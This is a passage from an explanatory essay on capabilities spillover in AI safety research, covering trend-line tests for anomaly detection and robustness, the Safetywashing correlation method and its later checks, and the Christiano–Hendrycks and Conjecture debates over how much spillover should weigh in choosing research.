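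Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing that an input is unlike the training data. A detector scores how strange each image is. The usual measure of its quality, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. They plotted AUROC against ImageNet accuracy for various ordinary networks, and the points rose along a line. A method that only raised accuracy moved a network along this line, while a method designed for anomaly detection moved it above the line with little change in accuracy. The line would reach only about 88% AUROC at 100% accuracy, so greater accuracy alone would not produce a perfect detector.

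Here is an invented example. Suppose the trend among existing networks is

$$\text{AUROC} = 38 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy},$$

with both in percent, and that three teams start from the same baseline network.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC on the trend | Distance above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| method P | 82% | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| method Q | 76% | 78% | 76% | 2 points |
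| method R | 80% | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Method P improves detection by 3 points and method Q by 2. But the trend predicts all of P's improvement for a network with 82% accuracy, so only Q makes differential progress. Method R beats the trend by more than Q does, but it also adds 4 points of accuracy. A method can therefore beat the trend and still cause capabilities spillover. AugMix looked like method R when its inventors compared it with plain training.

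### Effective robustness

A similar test already existed for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They used 78 standard classifiers to estimate $\beta(x)$, the accuracy on a harder test set that usually goes with a clean accuracy of $x$. The *effective robustness* of a classifier $f$ is its distance above that estimate:

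$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{hard}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose one classifier scores 80% on clean images and 75% on the harder ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. If standard classifiers with those clean accuracies usually score 72% and 80% on the harder images, the first classifier's effective robustness is 3 points and the second's is −4, even though the second gets more of the harder images right.

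A classifier can also end up above the line because its clean accuracy fell. Taori and colleagues therefore added *relative robustness*, the accuracy on the harder images with a technique minus the accuracy without it. On a test scored on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5. They got more of the difficult frames right than their low clean accuracy predicted, but fewer than a plainly trained ResNet-50. The first step of Hendrycks and Mazeika's procedure guards against this problem by checking whether the safety score itself went up.

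How much a technique appears to improve robustness depends on the test. On renditions such as paintings and toys, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one trained with AdvProp had 7.5. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to replicate the original ImageNet test, robustness techniques gave little or no effective robustness. Networks that beat the trend on artificial corruptions were only slightly more likely to beat it on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24), and beating the trend on PGD attacks was unrelated to beating it on ImageNetV2 (−0.05).

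A technique can also place a model above the line without being safety research. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), the CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, have high effective robustness on several collections of natural photographs. CLIP was a general advance in computer vision, and AdvProp was designed to improve clean accuracy.

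### A trend that bends

The trend-line test assumes one default relation between accuracy and safety. For anomaly detection, this is doubtful among the most accurate networks. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) found that accuracy was the best single predictor of anomaly detection performance. Among the most accurate fifth of models, however, the Spearman rank correlation between the two was only 0.34 to 0.43, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

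That comparison mixed architectures, whereas *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the architecture and data fixed. It tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes, using eight collections of unfamiliar images. Up to the plain network's accuracy of 76.2%, detection improved with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that point the correlation was −0.08, and over the whole range it was 0.04. Most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained. Among the more accurate ones, techniques such as mixup compressed the networks' internal representations and narrowed the range of their confidence scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

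For a technique that people add to an existing network, a trend among versions of that network is a better comparison than a trend across architectures, which mostly shows what happens when people switch to a larger or newer design. In the invented example, a recipe that added 2 points of accuracy and 1 point of AUROC would lie exactly on the trend across architectures. But if other recipes that add 2 points of accuracy to the same network leave detection unchanged or slightly worse, the extra point of AUROC is differential progress.

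### The method and results of *Safetywashing*

Ren and colleagues applied the same thinking to benchmarks instead of techniques, asking whether safety tests rank models in the same order as general capability does. If a test does, a developer can raise the score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

For language models, they built a capability score from 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results into a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. With those weights $w_j$, whose squares add up to 1, the score of model $i$ is

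$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}.$$

With only two benchmarks, positively correlated, each weight would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.41. With the 12 real benchmarks, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not had chat training. For vision models, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy instead.

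They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety test, with every test oriented so that higher means safer. As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another in chat models. They treated anything below 40% as low. The results for robustness were:

| Test | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 63 standard vision models | 97.9% |
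| PGD attacks on ImageNet | 63 adversarially trained vision models | −41.8% |
| ANLI | chat models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | chat models | 65.5% |
| jailbreaks written by people | chat models | −31.4% |
| jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | chat models | −42.8% |
| jailbreaks found with gradients (GCG) | chat models | −28.4% |

ANLI consists of language-understanding questions that people wrote to fool strong models of the time. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and other disturbances to questions from GLUE. The correlation was already 61.7% on the original GLUE questions, so the disturbances made little difference to it. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse.

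The two vision results come from different sets of models, so they don't measure the same population. The appendix lists 64 models for the PGD test, one more than the text mentions, and 51 of them are versions of four ResNets, each trained against attacks of various sizes. Training against larger attacks generally makes a network more robust and less accurate on clean images. Those 51 versions could therefore produce a negative correlation on their own, regardless of how robustness changes when people build better networks. Ren and colleagues had a good reason to choose adversarially trained models, though, because strong attacks fool nearly every ordinary classifier, leaving almost no differences in robustness to rank.

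The jailbreak results also depend on the type of model. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −31.4% among chat models but −79.2% among base models. Base models have little or no training in refusing requests, so presumably the more capable ones are just better at complying.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of an improvement. If every step up in capability added a hundredth of a point to a safety score, the correlation would be 100%, but the gain would be too small to advertise. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), raised this problem and suggested looking at how much scores vary between models, or how steeply they rise with capability. Adamk broadly agreed, and added that when scores barely differ between models, a method aimed at safety can stand out despite a high correlation.

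### Later checks

The idea of a single capability score has held up fairly well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a 2024 study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, in which 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73 with one another. It also describes a 2026 analysis by Kearns in which one factor explained 72% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found mixed results for safety tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept, which supports Ren and colleagues. This pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, the correlations with capability were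 negative.

But test format also mattered. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. In ANLI, a model chooses between a few labels, while in a jailbreak test it writes free text that has to be graded. Part of the contrast between them in the *Safetywashing* results may therefore come from format rather than robustness.

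Small samples are another problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. How often models correctly recognized harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, among the first nine models tested, but 0.16 among 20 models. The choice of score mattered just as much. R-Judge's official score, which puts more weight on catching unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU among the same 20 models.

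Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models. Even if those models were independent and capability had no relation to jailbreak resistance, chance alone would produce a rank correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty. Two of the three jailbreak correlations are within that range. Many of the models come from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. The safest interpretation is that greater capability did not make these chat models much harder to jailbreak, but the correlations are too weak to show that it made them easier.

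Studies also disagree on whether larger models are more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the combined success rate of attacks using random changes, masks, corruptions and renditions of images fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in a vision model's size. None of these attacks uses gradients to search for the worst change, as PGD does. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested how well 21 language models learned a task from examples in the prompt. Among those that could do the task, models with greater capacity tolerated more wrongly labelled examples. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a reward model, which grades other models' answers. The middle size was generally the most robust, and one attack, which inserts sentences into the text, succeeded more often as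 the models got larger.

### Tests that stop being distinct

A correlation can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models. For ImageNet-A, this is partly because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on these photographs, so greater accuracy on ImageNet hardly raised their scores. Among more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A researcher who adds one point of ImageNet accuracy to a strong network could therefore report an 8-point gain in robustness without beating the trend.

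Language tests built this way have also become outdated quickly. The designers of Swag, a test of common sense, filtered its questions against existing models. When the test came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the new language model BERT scored 86%. Other tests change more gradually. Adamk and colleagues say that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models than they are now.

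A technique from 2019 should be compared with a trend fitted to 2019 models, because a later trend may already include models that use the technique. For example, the 63 standard models in the ImageNet-A comparison include ResNet-50s trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix. If a robustness technique raises both clean accuracy and robustness and spreads through the field, the models that use it will help define the new trend, and its spillover will look like ordinary progress.

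### From a benchmark's correlation to a technique's effect

Even a correlation from the right year only compares finished models. It can point in the opposite direction from a technique's effect, as in this invented example:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| small | 70% | 40% |
| small, with the technique | 69% | 45% |
| large | 80% | 50% |
| large, with the technique | 79% | 55% |

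From lowest to highest clean accuracy, the four networks rank 2, 1, 4 and 3 for accuracy under attack. Each rank differs by 1 from its place in the order, so the squared differences add up to 4. With $n$ models and rank differences $d_i$, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6.$$

The technique lowered clean accuracy both times, and the positive correlation of 60% comes entirely from the difference between small and large networks. That correlation is far from low by the standards of *Safetywashing*, but it doesn't show that work on this kind of robustness is really work on capability.

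Another commenter on adamk and colleagues' post objected that the correlations reflect how AI has progressed so far. Newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers had more safety research to use, and someone could lower a correlation by including more models with safety training. Adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

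Measuring a technique's effect requires a controlled *ablation*, in which researchers train the same network on the same data with and without the technique. Taori and colleagues ran an ablation on the amount of training data, training networks on between a half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's images and testing them on ImageNetV2. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more data of the same kind moves a network along the line. Comparing finished models would not have settled this, because some networks trained on huge collections were above the line and others were not. An ablation needs several runs to detect gains of a few tenths of a point, because two runs of identical code can differ by that much.

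To help estimate the counterfactual gain, the experiment also has to include the best substitute, both alone and combined with the technique. Suppose the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 76.0% | 40.0% |
| substitute | 77.5% | 45.0% |
| new technique | 77.4% | 50.0% |
| both | 77.8% | 52.0% |

Compared with plain training, the new technique adds 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 10 points on corrupted images. But researchers would have had the substitute anyway, and they can now use both. Using both adds 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 7 points on corrupted images over the substitute alone. If somebody else would have found the technique a year later, the delay would have lost 0.3 point-years of capability and 7 of robustness. The length of the delay has to be estimated from the history of the field, because experiments on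 the networks can't measure it.

AugMix has something close to the first three rows, with the reduced version of AutoAugment as the substitute, but not the fourth.

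## How much spillover should weigh in choosing research

Even with good measurements, a researcher who fears advanced AI has to decide how much extra robustness would justify a small gain in capability. Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks argued about this in early 2023, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, using robustness as one of their examples. They also disagreed about whether making products more reliable counts as making them more capable. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give answers that people rate highly. Hendrycks had co-written the ImageNet-C, AugMix and PixMix papers.

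### A fixed rule or a weighted sum

Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capability, but doubted that researchers would pursue it well case by case. He thought the effects were uncertain, the rewards for making models more capable were large, and people easily persuaded themselves that their own project was an exception. He therefore wanted researchers to follow a rule of affecting general capabilities as little as possible, and to measure the effect. Such a rule may exclude some projects that would have improved the balance, but by this reasoning researchers are badly placed to judge which.

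Christiano preferred to judge a project by

$$\text{safety progress} - X \times \text{acceleration of capabilities},$$

where $X$ is the harm of a unit of acceleration relative to the good of a unit of safety. He would rather have 10 units of safety with 1 of capability than 1 unit of safety with none, where each unit takes about the same labour to find. The formula values the first project at $10 - X$ and the second at 1, so this preference implies that $X$ is below 9. Hendrycks's rule, taken strictly, would choose the second project.

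Christiano's main objection was that the rule would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building bigger models sooner to study their safety. Such work adds more to capability, and researchers can do most of it later, once those models exist anyway. Researchers who avoid all work with spillover would never do that work, rather than just postponing it.

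Defensive adversarial training easily passes Hendrycks's rule because it lowers clean accuracy. AugMix passes only if researchers compare it with the best substitute. It fails if they compare it with plain training, and following the rule would then have deprived the field of a real gain in robustness while preventing almost no gain in capability.

Christiano's calculation also needs that comparison, along with a length of delay and a value for $X$, and each extra guess leaves more room for wishful thinking. Both men also had their own work at stake, since Christiano was defending RLHF and Hendrycks had published on anomaly detection and adversarial robustness, and he listed the first and most of the second as free of spillover. A fixed rule is probably better suited to a large grant programme, where nobody can check every applicant's guesses, than to a researcher who has already run the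 controlled experiment.

### If accuracy researchers flooded in

Hendrycks expected that if adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, "the capabilities community would flood in and work on it", and he thought that safety researchers should then move to something else.

On this argument, others would do the work if safety researchers left. That is a reason to leave, because the work is no longer neglected. But it weakens the argument from spillover, because staying would do little harm if the accuracy gains would arrive at nearly the same time either way. Christiano made the same kind of replacement argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he wrote that it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that people would develop RLHF.

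The argument that someone else would have produced a capability gain anyway applies only to researchers who start after the gain is obvious. The first person to show that a robustness method raises accuracy may draw many others to it, so that person's counterfactual effect could be large. AdvProp is the closest historical case, but its ImageNet record among models trained without extra data lasted only four months.

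Accuracy researchers who adopt a robustness method might also drop the part that safety researchers care about. AdvProp, for example, discards its normalization layers for adversarial examples after training. If accuracy researchers drop a method's defensive use, the robustness work is still neglected, and safety researchers have a reason to continue it.

### Estimates for the whole field

Christiano also guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or less than about five weeks over ten years. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress. He called this a rough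 argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

A commenter on Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by an AI safety company, broke a similar estimate into three guesses:

- $A$ is the size of the safety field relative to the whole AI field, put at 1% or 10%.
- $B$ is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
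- $C$ is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, relative to the good of speeding up safety research by a month. The guess is 10.

Take the larger value of $A$. In the time it takes safety researchers to make a month of safety progress, they could have added about 0.1 months to capabilities by working on them directly. As a side effect of safety work they add a tenth of that, or 0.01 months. Each month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the cost is

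$$A \times B \times C = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.1,$$

or 10% of the value of the safety work. With $A$ at 1%, the cost is 1%.

The commenter thought that the main disagreement was over $B$. Many people in the safety community seemed to put it nearer to 1, and some put it at 10 for good alignment work. Changing only $B$ gives:

| $B$ | Cost if $A$ is 1% | Cost if $A$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
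| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, the harm from spillover cancels the whole benefit of the safety research. The disagreement over whether spillover is a minor concern or a reason to stop the research is therefore largely about this percentage, which nobody has measured.

The guesses also imply a value for Christiano's $X$. A given amount of labour moves a small field further than a large one. If the safety field is a tenth the size of the capabilities field, the labour that advances capabilities by one month would advance safety by ten months. With $C$ at 10, a unit of capability does about as much harm as a unit of safety does good, so $X$ is about 1. If $A$ is 1%, $X$ falls to 0.1, and both values are far below 9.

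Thousands of papers on adversarial robustness in vision have produced small gains in clean accuracy, which suggests a $B$ well below 1 for that field. This is a rough inference, because we don't know what the same people would have achieved by pursuing accuracy. $A$ would also be larger than the commenter's guess if it included everyone who worked on robustness for ordinary reasons.

Avoiding spillover also means losing some safety research. The commenter guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as shrinking all safety work by 30%, because the remaining topics would become crowded. Even if shrinking everything lost only 20% of the value, ruling out those topics would lose 40% or more, to prevent harm worth 1–10%. But projects can differ widely from the average. If one project in a hundred has a $B$ of 10 and the rest have almost none,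 the average is still 0.1, and avoiding that one project loses little safety work. Screening individual techniques therefore makes more sense than abandoning a subject such as robustness.

### "Others would have done it anyway"

The Conjecture post criticizes the habit of excusing capability gains on the grounds that someone else would soon have made them. It points out that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to one may not be obvious to the others. This warning is fair. For example, researchers neglected image augmentation for five years after AlexNet.

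*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that small early gains compound into large ones. Suppose capability grows as $C_0 e^{kt}$, and a discovery instantly adds as much progress as the field would otherwise have made in time $d$. Capability is then

$$C_0 e^{k(t+d)}.$$

The gap in capability keeps growing, but every later milestone comes earlier by exactly $d$. One reply to the post makes this point about exponential growth, but it holds for any growth curve in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. A discovery that puts progress one month ahead makes a dangerous system arrive one month earlier, however steep the curve becomes.

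Real progress also depends on things that take calendar time, such as building chip factories, so the shift could be smaller than $d$. It could be larger if an impressive result attracts new investment. An augmentation that adds 0.2 points of accuracy doesn't make researchers work faster, so its benefit lasts only until somebody else would have found it. But if a tool makes all research 10% faster and others would have found it six months later, the field stays about 0.6 months ahead even after that point. Almost all the robustness techniques in this history are like the augmentation.

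The post's remaining argument is that if every safety researcher made the same excuse, their small accelerations would add up. That is true, but the calculation with $A$, $B$ and $C$ already covers the whole field, and the total is small unless $B$ is large.

It is also unclear how harmful early acceleration was. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would let people underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. A commenter on the Conjecture post illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If a year's acceleration now brings dangerous systems only half a year closer, and time near the end is worth twice as much because safety research is more useful then, the two effects cancel. The commenter guessed that faster progress had been good on balance until about the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. On that view, the small gains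 from AugMix and AdvProp in 2019 may have done no harm. The guess depends on a judgment about how well the world would have used the extra time, so it is weak support for ignoring spillover.

### Whether headcounts miss the most important people

Estimates based on headcounts assume that safety researchers are about as good at advancing capabilities as anyone else. Another commenter in the Christiano–Hendrycks discussion doubted this, arguing that people who worry about advanced AI have thought harder about what it would look like and have produced some of the field's most valuable ideas. The commenter's example was Christiano's own work on human feedback.

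How much RLHF added to capabilities is disputed. In a reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that to RLHF. Christiano says in the post that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. If that is right, the counterfactual gain from RLHF was the difference between two similar methods, plus the effect of any delay there would have been without it, as with AugMix. The $10 billion estimate covers the whole effect of ChatGPT, including OpenAI's decision to release it to everyone at its own expense. Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and kept it for research.

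He also thought that willingness to spend money on larger models had mattered more than clever ideas, and that safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by spending it before others did, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they meant GPT-3 to be a large advance in capability, so it wasn't a by-product of safety research.

The founding of companies is a stronger objection to judging influence by headcount. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large share of recent progress, and both have close ties to the safety community. If a few safety-minded founders caused those companies to exist years earlier than they otherwise would have, their effect was far out of proportion to their numbers. Some people expect less of this in future because everyone in the field now knows the idea of building very general AI. Others reply that many researchers only repeat what has become respectable, and that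 the people who think seriously about where AI is heading still come up with the plans.

This may well show that the safety community as a whole accelerated AI by much more than 1%, but it is little help in choosing a research topic. Switching from robustness to anomaly detection doesn't reverse the founding of a company, and none of the robustness techniques in this history had a comparable effect.

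### Spillover in two models from 2026

Economic models of AI development have begun to include spillover, using assumed values. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* leaves spillover out of its main case, but also considers a regulator who must fix a division of computing power before knowing how safety research works. In three of the 13 possibilities for how it works, spillover is 0.2, meaning a unit of computing power spent on safety advances capability as much as 0.2 units spent on capability research.

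One of the regulator's plans keeps capability research at 50% of computing power and raises safety from 5% to 14.5%, at the expense of customers. The speed of research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so the spillover from the additional safety work multiplies that speed by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.145}{0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.05}} \approx 1.018.$$

In the model, spillover makes capability research about 1.8% faster. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, which the plan reduces to 58.05% without spillover and 58.68% with it. Spillover removes 0.63 points of the 16.95-point improvement, or about 4%. That is within the commenter's range of 1–10%, but the agreement is weak evidence because both results are based on guesses.

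Less intuitively, spillover can also lower risk in the model. Faster progress gives customers better AI models sooner, which offsets some of the service they lose to safety research. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore add more safety research while staying within the model's limit on customers' losses. This would reduce the risk to about 53%, lower than under the best comparable plan without spillover. The result depends on that limit, so it would not apply to a regulator who cared only about delaying dangerous systems.

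Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, is much stricter about spillover. Kapelko imagines a voluntary body that helps AI companies share resources, charges them for the acceleration this causes and spends the money on alignment research. A fraction $\rho$ of that spending leaks into capabilities. More funding can make safety research win the race only if

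$$\rho < \frac{s}{s + c},$$

where $s$ combines the productivity of safety spending with the time still available, and $c$ combines the strength of the leak with the amount of safety work still needed. If $s$ and $c$ are equal, the threshold is 50%. If $c$ is three times as large, it is 25%. Above the threshold, extra money speeds up capabilities too much to help. In a stricter version of the model, any leak at all eventually defeats the purpose if the budget keeps growing.

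Kapelko doesn't estimate the threshold for real research, but proposes funding only projects whose correlation with general capability, measured as in *Safetywashing*, is safely below it. This treats a correlation between finished models' scores as if it were the share of funding that spills over into capabilities, so a controlled experiment on each technique would be a better filter.

Neither model accounts for whether other researchers would have produced the capability gains from spillover anyway. Both may therefore overstate the harm from a technique like AugMix, which had close substitutes.

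### Whether AI shortens the wait for rediscovery

If AI systems do more of the research, someone else may find a missing technique sooner, so the counterfactual gain from any one paper should shrink. The frontier-compute model assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of its scenario, for the same computing power, with alternative assumptions of 3 and 30 times. The paper is also a small piece of evidence that AI now does some of the work, since its author used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, though it doesn't report how much time this saved.

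The effect on rediscovery is an inference. Suppose other groups would find an augmentation at a rate of two a year, as in the earlier invented example, and AI speeds up their search as much as research in general. A tenfold speed-up would cut the average wait from six months to about 18 days. For an idea with a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, it would cut the wait from ten years to about one. The speed-up saves the most time on ideas that few people were looking for.

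The assumption is also least safe for those ideas. AutoAugment's automatic search only combined edits that people had chosen, so it would never have come up with AdvProp's separate normalization layers. AI agents can search much more widely, but someone seeking only higher accuracy may still not have them study adversarial attacks.

A shorter wait reduces only some of the harm from spillover. Governments and the public would lose 18 days of preparation instead of six months. But if AI also speeds up safety research tenfold, those 18 days would contain as much safety research as the six months did.
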